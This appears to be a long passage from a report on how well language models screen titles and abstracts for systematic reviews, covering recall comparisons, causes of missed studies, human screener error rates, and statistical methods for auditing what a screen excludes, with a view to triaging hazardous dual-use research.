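GPT-4o kept all 63 studies that ended up in the review. This 100% figure is still uncertain, because a screen with a true miss rate of nearly 5% would have a one-in-20 chance of missing none of them. The 58% figure comes from only 12 records, and people later rejected all five that GPT-4o had excluded.

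These tests mostly measure performance on records that have abstracts. Sanghera and colleagues removed 8,604 records without one, and *SESR-Eval* removed 5,418. Homiar and colleagues left 1,151 such records from the original search for people to check and counted them as remaining work. Leaving these records to people is safer for hazard triage, where a new tool may come with only a brief description.

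### The same models on both sides of the gap

Differences in model quality can't explain much of the disagreement, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did well in some tests and badly in others. The specificities for SESR-Eval in this table follow from its published counts, recall and precision.

| Test | Model | Prompt | Reference standard | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SESR-Eval | GPT-4.1 | General | Screening decisions | 63% | about 86% |
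| otto-SR, five reviews | GPT-4.1 | Purpose-built system | Decisions after full text | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| SESR-Eval | GPT-4o | General | Screening decisions | 66% | about 86% |
| Cochrane, 800 records | GPT-4o | Strong lean towards inclusion | Final inclusion lists | 91% | 90% |
| Living review, original search | GPT-4o | Tuned on 1,045 records | Abstract-stage decisions | 91% | 89% |
| Living review, original search | GPT-4o | Tuned on 1,045 records | Final inclusion list | 100% | 88% |

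On the software reviews, both models had lower recall and lower specificity than in the other tests, so they were worse at separating relevant papers from irrelevant ones. A stricter threshold alone can't explain these results, because it would have raised specificity.

### Leaked answers and faulty labels

If a model's training data contained a published review and its list of included studies, the model could reproduce the answers without applying the criteria. This might have inflated the Cochrane results. But the training data could also have contained the software reviews, which appeared between 2017 and 2023, and this didn't improve the models' results much. Huotala and colleagues also note that the newest models, which had the most opportunity to train on the dataset, did only marginally better.

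*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) gives better evidence against leakage. It covers five health-related reviews, two of which were still under way, so their final decisions were very unlikely to be in any model's training data. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%. Leakage may raise some scores slightly, but models can reach high recall without it.

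Some labels are certainly faulty. Two of the 24 software reviews have no excluded papers, and Huotala and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions may have drawn on more than the title and abstract. Cochrane's labels also contain errors, if otto-SR is right that the original authors missed eligible studies.

Faulty labels may well distort the scores for particular reviews, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of the 59% loss. For them to explain most of it, around half of all the "relevant" labels would have to be wrong. Huotala and colleagues also point to a study by Mäntylä and colleagues (2026), in which researchers who had written earlier reviews screened new papers themselves and then examined where the models had gone wrong. The models' performance was modest there too, even though the labels came from the people who wrote the criteria.

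### Which human decisions count as correct

The effect of the reference standard is clearest in the living review, where the model's decisions stay the same and only the standard changes. Over the original search and both updates, GPT-4o kept 273 (90%) of the 303 records that people had kept at the abstract stage. It also kept every study that was finally included.

Final inclusion is an easier standard for a screen to meet than abstract-stage decisions. Reviewers keep many doubtful records at the abstract stage just to be safe, and a model judged on final inclusion isn't penalized for excluding those that later fail. Otto-SR and the Cochrane test both used decisions made after full-text reading, whereas SESR-Eval mostly uses earlier ones, so the reference standard explains part of the gap.

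The living review supports an effect of about 10 percentage points. The effect could be larger in the software reviews, because a model can miss many papers kept at the abstract stage without missing any that reach the final list. In the living review's original search, only 60 of the 290 papers kept at the abstract stage reached the final list. Rescoring the software results against each review's final list would show how many of the missed papers reached it.

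The abstract-stage standard usually suits hazard triage better, because experts will want to examine some items that turn out to be harmless. By that standard, even a carefully tuned GPT-4o missed one record in ten.

### Criteria that an abstract cannot settle

Some review criteria depend on facts that rarely appear in an abstract, such as where a paper was published or whether it was peer-reviewed. *SESR-Eval* kept these criteria because removing them might have biased the results. Human screeners can often look these facts up, but a model that sees only the title and abstract has to guess, and one wrong guess can exclude a relevant paper.

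Huotala and colleagues tested whether better criteria would help. They chose seven reviews in which the models had performed poorly and often disagreed. They deleted criteria that can't be judged from an abstract, split compound criteria, spelled out abbreviations, turned negative statements into positive ones and defined vague terms using the text of the reviews. In these reviews, the eight newer models missed an average of 88% of the relevant records with the original criteria and 83% with the new ones.

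Much of this small gain came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which missed 21 fewer of the roughly 107 relevant records, while each of the other models missed between one and eight fewer. In a review of diversity in software engineering, recall stayed close to zero even after the team deleted five criteria that depended on publication details. The sample had only about seven relevant records from that review, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the overall result.

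Clearer wording sometimes made the models agree more without making them much more accurate. In the review of minimum viable products, one inclusion criterion required that papers *not* be mainly about products other than software. When the team turned it into an exclusion criterion and spelled out an abbreviation, agreement on it rose from 0.14 to 0.75, but recall for the review rose only from 1% to 9%.

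Another change slightly lowered average recall on the full sample, from 41% to 38%. Instead of asking each model for an overall decision, Huotala and colleagues used a prompt that explained more carefully how to apply the separate criteria, then had software combine the model's answers. A strict rule cannot overlook one doubtful criterion, as a model can when it makes the overall decision itself.

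Some misses therefore come from criteria that can't be judged from an abstract, but most of the loss remained after those criteria were removed. Huotala and colleagues suspect that the models lack background that reviewers take for granted, such as what the review is meant to find out. The rewriting test is consistent with this, since the team clarified the rules but added little about their purpose.

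### Clinical criteria and tuned prompts

The remaining explanations are that medical reviews ask easier questions and that the successful teams adapted their prompts to the task. Both have good support, but they are hard to separate because most tests with high recall had both advantages.

Clinical criteria often concern facts that an abstract states directly. The final prompt in the living review contained eight questions for GPT-4o, including whether the participants were human, whether they had depression and whether the study was a randomised trial. Software-engineering criteria more often depend on what a paper is mainly about, or whether it covers a subject in enough depth.

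Agreement between models gives some indication of which criteria are clear. In the software reviews, AC1 was usually above 0.9 for whether a paper was in English, and 0.97 for whether its topic was the quality of code comments. It was only 0.26 for whether a paper merely mentioned the prioritisation of technical debt (the future cost of shortcuts in code) in its introduction. But agreement was also high, at 0.88, on the vague criterion of whether certain design flaws played "an important part" in a study.

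Models can screen medical studies poorly too. GPT-5.1's recall was 0.32 to 0.72 on Cochrane abstracts, and the small model described earlier missed 52% of the relevant studies in a biomedical review. Accuracy probably depends more on how well the criteria match the information in the abstracts than on the academic field.

The effect of prompts is easier to demonstrate, because researchers can change only the wording. When Sanghera and colleagues told models more strongly to favour inclusion, the models kept more records, and recall generally rose as precision fell. Huotala and colleagues report that Józwiak and colleagues (2026) improved recall by 3.7% to 37.1% by optimising prompts for recent models. The general prompt in *SESR-Eval* asked whether relevance was "clearly met", which probably encouraged the models to exclude doubtful papers that a cautious screener would keep.

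Asking models to be lenient is not enough, however. *SESR-Eval* also had models rate each paper from 1 to 7 and tested lower thresholds for inclusion. At the lowest threshold, recall reached 100%, but the models kept nearly every paper, so precision fell to 12%, the share of relevant papers in the dataset. On average, no threshold came close to the study's target.

Besides shifting the threshold, Homiar and colleagues spent three months revising their prompts. They tried each version on about 50 labelled records at a time, looked for errors and changed the wording, aiming to find every relevant record. The final version named two antidepressants that counted as relevant drugs and stated that chronic depression counted as depression. Additions like these give the model information that the original criteria left unstated. Checking each change against human decisions also shows whether it helps,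 which may be why this tuning succeeded when a general clarification of the software prompts did not.

The high scores therefore most likely come from prompts developed for the particular review and criteria that can be judged from abstracts, with a further boost from the easier reference standard. Whether hazard triage can use such criteria depends on how the hazard policy defines its categories. Developing the prompts requires labelled examples. Homiar and colleagues could draw on thousands of earlier human decisions and put 50 relevant records into their first large batch, but hazard triage has no comparable set.

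## Which studies are missed, and why

Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons screening misses particular studies, which recall figures don't explain. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, they examined the papers on which models and people had disagreed in six software-engineering reviews.

The six reviews had 1,044 papers in total, on subjects such as time pressure, women in open-source projects and the use of AI to test software. In four reviews, at least two researchers screened the papers and agreed on each decision, while a single researcher judged the papers in the other two. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, plus Claude Haiku 4.5 for one review. All three are small, cheap models from 2025, and they received the criteria without worked examples. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is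 perfect, ranged from 0.52 to 0.77.

The team found 59 wrong inclusions and 49 wrong exclusions. A wrong exclusion counts here even if only one of the models made it.

| Cause of the wrong exclusion | Cases |
|---|---|
| Model misread the topic or mishandled a criterion, including negations | 14 |
| Model read a key term too narrowly | 12 |
| Title and abstract left out necessary information | 10 |
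| Model excluded a paper because the topic was not its main focus | 5 |
| Model combined the criteria wrongly | 4 |
| People overlooked the paper and a model found it | 4 |

A seventh cause, giving too much weight to keywords, produced only wrong inclusions. For example, a model kept a diabetes study in the review of women in open source because the patients' insulin system used open-source software.

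### Terms, negations and thin abstracts

Many disagreements over key terms came from criteria that left the terms undefined. In the time-pressure review, a model excluded papers about security audits and the design of user experiences because it did not count these as software development tasks. In a review of testing in industry, a model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not class the company as part of the software industry, whereas the researcher counted any company that develops software. Gemini made the opposite mistake in the same review, treating almost any claim of industrial relevance as proof that a study had taken place in industry. If a vote from either Gemini or GPT-4.1 mini had been enough to keep a paper, the screen would have kept 228 of the 445 papers, while the researcher kept 33.

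Models also applied criteria more strictly than people do at this stage. Gemini excluded a paper on using language models for testing, code generation and bug fixing because testing was only one of its subjects, but the researcher kept it for full-text reading. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* reports the same pattern in medicine, where models were more likely to exclude a study when the inclusion criteria were complex. After the team changed the prompt to tolerate small mismatches, recall rose to 0.98, although the confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.00.

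Negations also caused errors. One exclusion criterion in the time-pressure review read "The task studied is not a software development task." Gemini usually got this criterion right, but it sometimes gave a correct rationale and then made the wrong decision. GPT-4.1 mini had no trouble with it. The same review required papers to meet only one of two inclusion criteria, but the models sometimes required both. Mäntylä and colleagues then had the models judge each criterion separately and used ordinary software to combine the answers, which exposed four wrong exclusions. This corrects faulty logic but doesn't make a model more lenient, which may be why a similar change slightly lowered recall in the larger software-engineering test.

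Abstracts that leave out relevant details are harder to deal with. One paper on estimating the effort of software projects didn't mention expert judgement, the subject of the review, in its title or abstract. The researchers kept it in case the full text discussed expert judgement, but the model excluded it. Unusual wording also causes misses. In *Identifying Evidence-Based Nudges in Biomedical Literature with Large Language Models* (2026), most misses came from abstracts that described nudges (small changes that steer people's choices) in non-standard terms or framed them unconventionally.

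People make these mistakes too. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) describes a review in which paired screeners wrongly excluded 11 of 134 eligible publications because the titles and abstracts were uninformative. In another project, a screener missed a study of oxygen therapy because its title contained the word "ventilation".

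Better models will probably make fewer errors with negations and combined criteria, but they still can't recover information that an abstract leaves out, and they can only guess what an undefined term means to a particular team. Some newer models miss studies even on a fairly concrete medical question. In *CARF* (2026), Claude Sonnet-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.3 looked for articles with data on causes of death, without any training for the task, and each missed between 10 and 13 of 166. For hazard triage, abstracts that leave out information are the most worrying of these causes, because researchers doing dual-use work may have reasons not to mention the hazard.

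### When the model was right

In four of the 49 cases, the people had made the mistake. Two researchers overlooked a paper about time pressure and improvisation in a software team, the exact topic of their review, and both models kept it. In the review of women in open source, people excluded a paper because its abstract contained little about participation. A model kept it, and after a closer look the researchers agreed that it should be included. They changed their minds after reading the model's reasons, so a persuasive explanation may have influenced some of these reversals.

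A model can also be right to exclude a paper that people have labelled relevant. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) tested models on a Cochrane review of stem-cell treatment after heart attacks. Two trained reviewers rechecked every record where all ten runs of a leading model contradicted the label, and they changed five labels from "include" to "exclude". The Cochrane review had listed every publication connected with an eligible trial, including some that did not meet the criteria themselves, so the original screening was probably not careless. With the old labels, a perfect screen would have seemed to miss about 5% of the relevant records.

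### How many studies people miss

A fair test of a model compares it with human screeners, who also miss studies. The best experiment on how many they miss is a randomised trial, *Single reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent relevant studies* (2020). In it, 280 people used a Cochrane crowdsourcing platform to make 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. Single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed about 3%. Pairs also wrongly kept 31% of the irrelevant abstracts, compared with 21% for single screeners.

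Professional screeners vary a lot in how many studies they miss. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the median screening missed 5% of the studies, based on 23 single screenings by nine reviewers. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* reports that single screening missed 9% in a large and varied collection of reviews.

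| Who screened | Relevant studies missed |
|---|---|
| Single screeners in the randomised trial | 13% |
| Pairs in the randomised trial | 3% |
| Experienced single screeners (Waffenschmidt and colleagues) | median 3%, range 0–21% |
| Less experienced single screeners (Waffenschmidt and colleagues) | median 13%, range 0–58% |
| Pair in the review described by Affengruber and colleagues | 8% |
| Pairs in the otto-SR test | 18% |

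Experience does not reliably prevent screeners from missing studies. In *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, a later study of 33 single screenings, Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues (2023) found that the most experienced screeners wrongly excluded about twice as many studies as those with average experience, for reasons the researchers did not investigate.

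*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) reports that 10.76% of decisions in 25 reviews were wrong. This is not a miss rate, because it also counts papers that a screener kept and the team later rejected. The reviews included 5.48% of the records, and at least one of the two screeners had kept each of those, so at most half the decisions on them were wrong exclusions. Wrong exclusions can therefore account for at most about 2.7 of the 10.76 percentage points.

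Pairs of people, the usual standard for a careful review, thus miss 3% to 18% of relevant studies. Many of the model results in the previous section fall within that range, and the worst fall far outside it. But these figures come from different reviews, some much harder than others, so it is most useful to compare people and models on the same records.

### Nine screens of the same records

Figalová and colleagues made that comparison in their review of how people read social meaning into gaze. The criteria were hard to apply because some papers that track people's eyes don't study what a look means, and some that do study it don't use the expected words. The review's lead screened all 1,131 records, and four trained psychology students divided the same records among themselves. The researchers also did seven complete model runs in March 2026, using the ordinary chat interfaces of ChatGPT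 and Gemini. The table shows how many records each screen kept and how many of the 316 verified eligible papers it missed.

| Screen | Records kept | Eligible papers missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 477 | 54 | 82.9% |
| Four students | 509 | 56 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100 records | 493 | 55 | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, same procedure repeated | 509 | 54 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, groups of 10 | 503 | 64 | 79.7% |
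| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 391 | 105 | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, files of about 100 | 641 | 51 | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, files of about 100 | 714 | 72 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all records at once | 667 | 107 | 66.1% |

The best model runs and both human screens had recall between 82% and 84%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had slightly higher recall than the others, finding three more eligible papers than the lead but keeping 164 more records. Only 84 of the 316 papers passed all nine screens. Seven passed only one, which was the lead's screen for six papers and the students' for the other. These results may overstate the lead's performance, because the lead also made the final eligibility decisions alone.

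GPT-5.4 missed almost twice as many eligible papers when it received all the records in one file. The comparison doesn't prove that file size was the cause, but it does mean that a recall figure applies to the whole procedure, not just the model. Fagerberg and colleagues varied the number of records per prompt more systematically. GPT-5 mini's recall fell from 0.88 with 200 records to 0.48 with 400, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached 0.98 with all 790 at once. With 100 records per prompt, all four of their models had a recall of at least 0.95. Their review was limited to randomised trials of one treatment for one condition, which are much easier to recognise in an abstract than the social meaning of gaze.

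### What a single exclusion is worth

The two GPT-5.4 runs with files of about 100 records were done one day apart, with the same prompt, files and record order. Their overall results were almost identical, and they agreed on 1,037 of the 1,131 records (91.7%), compared with 72.8% agreement between the lead and the students. But 29 eligible papers passed only one of the two runs.

| | Repeat run kept it | Repeat run excluded it |
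|---|---|---|
| First run kept it | 247 eligible papers | 14 |
| First run excluded it | 15 | 40 |

Of the 55 eligible papers that the first run excluded, the repeat run kept 15, or 27%. So even if a screen's average recall is stable, it can exclude a particular paper in one run and keep it in another. When a hazard screen sets a paper aside, the decision may likewise be partly due to chance.

Running the model again is only a partial remedy, because it missed 40 of the 55 papers both times. If the runs had made independent errors, they would have shared about nine misses (55 × 54 / 316). Most of the misses were evidently systematic, meaning that something about the paper, the prompt or the model made exclusion likely every time. The lead and the students had only six misses in common among the eligible papers, compared with about ten expected from independent errors. Combining different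 models may not help as much as combining different people, because the models in the software-engineering tests agreed closely.

### Misses that nobody checks

The overlap between the human screens was probably larger than it looks, because of a problem called partial verification. Reviewers confirm that a paper is eligible by reading it in full, but they read only the papers that at least one screen kept. An eligible paper that every screen excluded is therefore left out of the recall calculation. If a review has one screener and no other check, the final list includes only eligible papers which that screener kept, so the apparent recall is 100% however many others the screener missed.

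In the gaze review, the lead, the students, and one run each of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 did the four screens that determined which papers the team would try to read. A later GPT-5.4 run with groups of 10 kept 13 of the 209 records that all four had excluded. Figalová and colleagues rechecked those 13 abstracts and judged 11 clearly irrelevant and two uncertain enough to deserve a full reading. The later run gets no credit for those two, even if both are eligible.

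If 10 of the 209 records were eligible, the lead's recall would fall from 82.9% to 80.4%, which matters little. The combined recall of the lead and the students would fall from 98.1% to 95.1%, and their shared misses would rise from 6 to 16. Partial verification therefore undermines the highest recall figures most, because when a screen appears to miss very few studies, a few undetected misses can multiply its miss rate.

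The same gap affects the human miss rates, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an abstract wrongly excluded by both reviewers disappears from the process. It also affects benchmarks built from old reviews, which treat any paper the original team overlooked as irrelevant. otto-SR found eligible studies that Cochrane reviews had missed, which suggests that such papers are not rare. In hazard triage, experts can measure precision by reading only the flagged papers, but to estimate recall they would also need to check a random sample of the excluded ones.

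### When a missed study changes the conclusion

Systematic reviews tolerate some missed studies because most of them combine several results. In a meta-analysis, which pools studies into a weighted average, losing one study moves the pooled result by

shift = w × (pooled result − study's result) / (W − w)

where w is the lost study's weight and W is the total weight of all the studies. (Some methods also reweight the studies that remain.) If 20 studies have equal weight, losing one moves the average by a nineteenth of the distance between that study and the pooled result. With four studies it moves by a third of that distance. A study that agrees with the others can disappear without changing the average at all, although the result becomes less certain.

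Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, removed publications at random from 32 Cochrane reviews with 824 outcomes between them. With one publication removed from each review, 95% of the outcomes stayed the same. With five removed, average recall fell to 63% and 76% of the outcomes stayed the same. Many outcomes didn't change only because the removed publications had contributed nothing to them. About half of the outcomes depended on one or two studies, and removing five publications from each review left about 80 outcomes with no data.

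Small meta-analyses are common. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, recalculated the main result of 2,512 Cochrane reviews, which had a median of four studies each. They simulated searching PubMed alone, which missed about 11% of the studies. In about 10% of the reviews, the estimated treatment effect changed by at least 20% or no data remained. In a survey they cite, guideline developers and policymakers said they would tolerate a similar risk, a median of 10%, that a rapid review gave the wrong answer.

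There is less evidence from real screening errors, but it is similar. A 2019 review by Waffenschmidt and colleagues found seven cases of screening by a single reviewer in which researchers had recalculated the results without the missed studies. The findings changed substantially in three cases, all screened by the same less experienced reviewer, who had missed between 17% and 58% of the studies. The other four were screened by experienced reviewers, and the missed studies had little or no effect. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* compared nine rapid reviews with full Cochrane reviews. Seven of the rapid reviews reached the same conclusion as the full review, and two had too little information to reach one.

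Recall alone doesn't show which missed studies will matter. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* checked its first screen against a second procedure and recovered three eligible studies, two of which were among the more consequential in the review.

Reviews can also recover studies that a screener missed. In the 2023 study, single screeners wrongly excluded 29 studies, but 24 of them were found through reference lists, trial registries and other sources, and the remaining five would not have changed any conclusion. The team that wrongly excluded 11 publications recovered all of them from the reference lists of the studies it had kept. This works because research on a medical question tends to cite earlier research on the same question. Hazard triage is less likely to benefit, because a preprint posted last week has few citations or none, and the other hazardous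 papers a screen catches may be on unrelated subjects.

In hazard triage, finding 99 hazardous papers does nothing to reduce the harm that the hundredth could cause. Suppose that one paper in a hundred accounts for 90% of the expected harm and the other 99 share the rest equally. A screen that misses five of the hundred at random has a recall of 95%, whichever five it misses. It has a 19 in 20 chance of letting through about 0.5% of the expected harm and a 1 in 20 chance of letting through more than 90%.

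The chance that a screen misses a paper may depend on how dangerous the paper is. Blatantly dangerous work could be easy to recognise, which would make the screen safer than one would judge from its recall alone. But the most consequential paper may also be the most novel, described in terms that nobody anticipated when writing the prompt, and unusual wording is one reason models exclude relevant papers. A test of a hazard screen should therefore report how many items the screen missed and how serious each one was.

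## How to audit what a screen has excluded

An audit of a hazard screen estimates how many dangerous items the screen has missed. The main method is to have people check an elusion sample, which is a random sample of the excluded items. The mathematics is simple, but when hazards are rare, people have to read many items.

### The steps of an audit

A team should plan the audit before it runs the screen:

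1. Fix the criteria, the prompt, the model version and the treatment of unclear answers. Decide what recall the screen must reach, and with what confidence.
2. Test the screen on labelled items that played no part in writing the prompt.
3. Run the screen on the real stream of papers or tools and save every decision.
4. Draw a random sample from the excluded pile.
5. Have people judge the sampled items without knowing what the screen decided.
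6. Calculate the lowest recall that is consistent with what they found.
7. If that figure is below the target, read a larger sample or widen the screen, for example by lowering its threshold.

A team that chooses its target after seeing the results can settle for whatever the screen achieved. Madeyski and colleagues therefore want the people affected by missed evidence to set the largest acceptable loss in advance.

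Step 2 needs fresh items because a prompt can become fitted to the examples its writers used. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, compares two medical students who took an exam. One scored 68% without cheating. The other scored 95% after seeing a leaked copy of the exam, so that score is very weak evidence of what the student knows.

In step 5, the team can hide the screen's decisions from the judges by mixing the sample with flagged items and a few known hazards. The known hazards also show how often the judges miss one. In the randomised trial described earlier, single screeners missed 13% of relevant abstracts. If the judges missed hazards at that rate, the team would need a sample about 15% larger to support the same conclusion.

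The judges should also see more than the model saw, at least for doubtful items. If they read only the abstract, the audit can't detect hazards that the abstract leaves out, and its recall figure covers only hazards visible in abstracts.

### What a clean sample proves

Let r be the share of the excluded pile that is hazardous. The chance that n randomly chosen items include no hazards is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest r that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

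n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If a random sample of n items contains no misses, the miss rate in the pile is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

That miss rate is a share of the excluded items, so even a low rate can mean many missed hazards when a screen excludes many items. Suppose a screen has found 200 hazards and excluded 50,000 items, and people find no hazards in a random sample of 1,500 excluded items. The miss rate is then below 3/1,500, or 0.2%. But 0.2% of 50,000 is 100 missed hazards, so recall could be as low as 200/300, or 67%.

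With F hazards found and N items excluded, the clean sample needed to show a recall of R is roughly

n ≈ 3 × (N / F) × R / (1 − R)

For 95% recall in the example, that is 3 × 250 × 19, or about 14,000 items.

The rule of three treats the pile as infinite, which overstates the sample needed when the sample is a large part of the pile. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) gives a test for a finite pile. The test starts from the smallest number of misses that would put recall below the target, which here is 11, because 200/210 is just above 95% and 200/211 is just below. If the pile contained 11 hazards, the chance that a sample of n items would include none of them is about (1 − n/50,000)¹¹, which falls to 5% when n is about 11,900.

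| Clean sample from 50,000 excluded items | Misses still possible | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 297 | 40% |
| 1,500 | 98 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 28 | 88% |
| 12,000 | 10 | 95% |
| 25,000 | 4 | 98% |

At a minute per abstract, reading 12,000 items would take 200 hours, which is still much less than reading all 50,000 would take. When hazards are rarer, the audit uses up more of the savings. In the earlier worked example, with a prevalence of 0.1%, the screen found 97 hazards and excluded nearly 98,000 items. Showing 95% recall there would take a clean sample of about 38,000.

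A good screen can also fail this test. If the screen in the table had missed only five hazards, its true recall would be 97.6%, but a sample of 12,000 would have about a 75% chance of including at least one of them. After finding a miss, the team can add that hazard to the ones it has found and keep sampling. If no more turn up, the screen passes the finite-pile test at about 16,900 items. Checking the result repeatedly gives a poor screen extra chances to pass by luck. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen don't formally correct for this, although their random-sampling rule stopped too early in only 3.3% of test runs.

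A single miss in a small sample is quite informative. One hazard among 1,500 sampled items suggests about 33 among all the excluded items, which would make recall about 86%. The 95% upper bound is about 158 hazards, which would make recall only 56%.

An audit needs a random sample of the excluded items, in addition to a check of those that came closest to the threshold. Checking only the closest items saves effort and is a good way to recover missed hazards, but it provides no evidence about the rest, which may include the strangest papers.

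Larger streams require auditing a smaller share of the excluded items, because the sample size depends mainly on the ratio of excluded items to hazards found. If a screen excluded 500,000 items and found 2,000 hazards, finding no hazards in a sample of about 14,000 excluded items, under 3% of the total, would show 95% recall. A team could therefore build up its sample over several years, provided that the screen stayed the same.

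### Planting known hazards

A test that takes less work is to add known hazards to the items being screened and count how many the screen flags. If its recall is R, the chance that it flags all m planted items is Rᵐ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%, a screen that flags 59 out of 59 has a recall above 95% with 95% confidence. If it misses one, the same conclusion requires 93 planted items.

| Known items found | Recall shown with 95% confidence |
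|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | above 53% |
| 8 of 8 | above 69% |
| 20 of 20 | above 86% |
| 59 of 59 | above 95% |
| 92 of 93 | above 95% |
| 299 of 299 | above 99% |

The top two rows come from a real test. *Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes five models that screened 500 records, eight of them relevant, from a review of urban green space and mental health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large found all eight, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found seven, and DeepSeek V3 found three. A model that found all eight could still miss three in ten relevant studies in a larger sample, and DeepSeek's result is consistent with a recall of up to 71%, so the test barely separates the best models from the worst. The researchers also refined their prompt using outputs from the same 500 records, which they acknowledge may have inflated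 the results.

Planted items give a valid estimate only if they resemble the hazards nobody knows about, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Known hazards may have been recognised because their danger was obvious. The model's training data may also have included the planted paper and warnings about it. Suppose that 80% of the hazards in a stream resemble the planted ones, and that the screen finds 98% of those but only half of the others. The test would give a recall of 98%, but the true figure would be about 88%.

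Choosing the known items at random solves this problem. In the "target" method, people read randomly chosen records until they have found a set number of relevant ones. They then read the collection again in order of predicted relevance until all of those records have reappeared. *Modelling Stopping Criteria for Search Results using Poisson Processes* (2019) credits Cormack and Grossman with the method, which guarantees a minimum recall with a specified probability. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, ran it on 135 outcomes from reviews of diagnostic tests. With five target records, average recall was 99.9% and a third of the documents went unread. (By the formula above, finding five out of five guarantees only 55%.)

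However, random selection means that planting items no longer reduces how much people have to read. If one item in 1,000 is hazardous, they would have to read about 5,000 items to find five hazards and 59,000 to find 59. Planted items are therefore most useful for detecting clear failures. A team can find out in an afternoon if a screen misses several obvious hazards, but a screen that catches them all still needs an elusion sample.

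Madeyski and colleagues advise against calculating confidence intervals from the binomial distribution, which the table above uses, because it treats abstracts as independent. They prefer to draw repeated subsamples from the validation sample, but that can't replace the rule of three, because every subsample of a clean sample is also clean. Their objection matters less for an elusion sample, where the random draw justifies the calculation even if many of the papers are alike. It matters more for planted items, because 59 papers on a few similar subjects may amount to far fewer than 59 separate tests.

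### Stopping rules for ranked screening

Some screening software ranks items instead of sorting them into included and excluded piles. People read from the top, and the software usually updates the ranking as they go. When they stop, the unread items become the excluded pile. A hazard screen that scores each item could work the same way.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen designed their finite-pile test for this situation. Reviewers read in ranked order for a while, then switch to reading the remaining items at random. They stop reading once the test shows, with 95% confidence, that recall is at or above the target. In a variant, the software treats the most recent ranked items as a random sample, so reviewers can keep reading in ranked order. The researchers compared both versions with simpler rules on 21 review datasets.

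| Rule for stopping | Runs that missed the 95% recall target | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a random sample of unread items | 3.3% | 15% on average |
| Test on the latest ranked items | 0.95% | 17% on average |
| 50 irrelevant items in a row | 39% | 41% on average |
| Reaching a total estimated from an initial sample | 39.7% | most often 0% |

Simple rules for when to stop screening either stop too early or save no work, and newer evidence supports this. *When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,000 simulated screenings on five datasets with the ranking tool ASReview. The average share of records that had to be read to find the last relevant study ranged from 2.9% to 76.9% across the datasets. No rule based on a fixed percentage of records or a fixed run of irrelevant ones worked on all five, and estimating the total number of relevant studies from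 an initial sample was reliable in only 2% of simulations.

*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a sound stopping rule must let users set a recall target, state the confidence that they have reached it, and have no settings that users could choose correctly only with hindsight. The rule "stop after 50 irrelevant items" meets none of these requirements.

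Even a sound rule saves little reading when relevant papers are rare. In one of the 2020 datasets, the ranking had found 45 of the 47 relevant papers with 5,029 papers still unread. To show 95% recall at that point, a reviewer would have to rule out that three or more of the unread papers were relevant, which would take a random sample of nearly 3,200 with no relevant papers in it.

The variant that uses ranked items saves slightly more work, but it assumes that recently read items are at least as likely to be relevant as unread ones. An unfamiliar kind of hazard could break that assumption, because the model might rank it near the bottom with the harmless papers. Random sampling is therefore safer for hazard triage.

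Fletcher and Stevenson instead propose stopping when there is enough evidence to answer the review's question. One version stopped after finding 31% of the relevant documents on average, yet in 97% of cases it led to the same conclusion about a test's false positive rate as using all the evidence. This makes sense for a review that pools its studies, but a hazard screen doesn't combine its items into a single answer.

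### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same idea works with two screens. If one finds n₁ hazards, the other finds n₂ and both find m of the same ones, then the estimated total is

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The share of the second screen's hazards that the first also found, m/n₂, estimates the first screen's recall. Chao's estimator extends the idea to several screens. It estimates how many items they all missed as f₁² / (2 × f₂), where f₁ is the number that exactly one screen found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies it to deciding when to stop reading. This approach is useful for hazard triage because experts need to check only flagged items,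 rather than thousands of excluded ones.

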